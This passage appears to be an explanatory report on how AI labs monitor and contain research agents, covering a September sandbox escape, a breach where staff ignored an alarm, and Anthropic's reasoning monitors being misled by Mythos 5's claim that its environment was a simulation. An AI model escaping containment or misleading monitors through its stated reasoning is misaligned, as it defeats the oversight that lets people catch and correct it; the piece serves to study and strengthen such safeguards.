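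The claim is also about an attack that OpenAI had already studied closely. Engineers who know what an attack looked like can build a monitor that recognises it, so catching that attack is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a different one. A replay also can't establish how staff would respond. When a security tool raised an alarm two weeks before the breach, staff let the run continue.

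The September escape is better evidence because nobody knew it was coming. OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes, whereas in the summer the company had taken days to understand what its agents were doing. But one of its monitors did not cover that training environment and so missed the escape.

Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its own incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set checks a model's reasoning after a run for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed Mythos 5's, because the model's talk of a simulation misled them.

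That failure is a strong argument for monitoring more than the agent's reasoning. If a program checks only whether traffic has left a sealed network, the agent's explanations cannot change the result. But that check would be useless in a test that deliberately allows internet access, where the monitor has to judge what the agent is doing and perhaps why. Anthropic is trying to make its after-the-fact monitors harder to mislead.

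In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using on 21 July to watch its internal agents.

Tests before release have a similar weakness. Anthropic's tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave, because none included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the environment was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

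### Beyond the research sandbox

All these practices are strictest while a model is confined for research. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets its staff use it for real work, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. It first tests the model's behaviour, partly by replaying records of past programming work, and then relies more on the model's training, filters and monitoring than on isolation. By default, a second model must also review risky actions when staff use OpenAI's programming agent. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

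Anthropic reported on 31 August that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had recently signed a letter calling for the industry to coordinate more on how fast it develops stronger models. The company wants a lawful way to do this that others can verify, as soon as possible. In its September assessment, Anthropic argues that pacing development would give safety and security research time to keep up with models' abilities.

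A company that pauses alone faces delays like those OpenAI described in August, while its competitors can carry on. Coordination would reduce that disadvantage, but Anthropic says it requires governments as well as companies. Until they agree, each developer largely decides for itself when its containment is good enough to end a pause.
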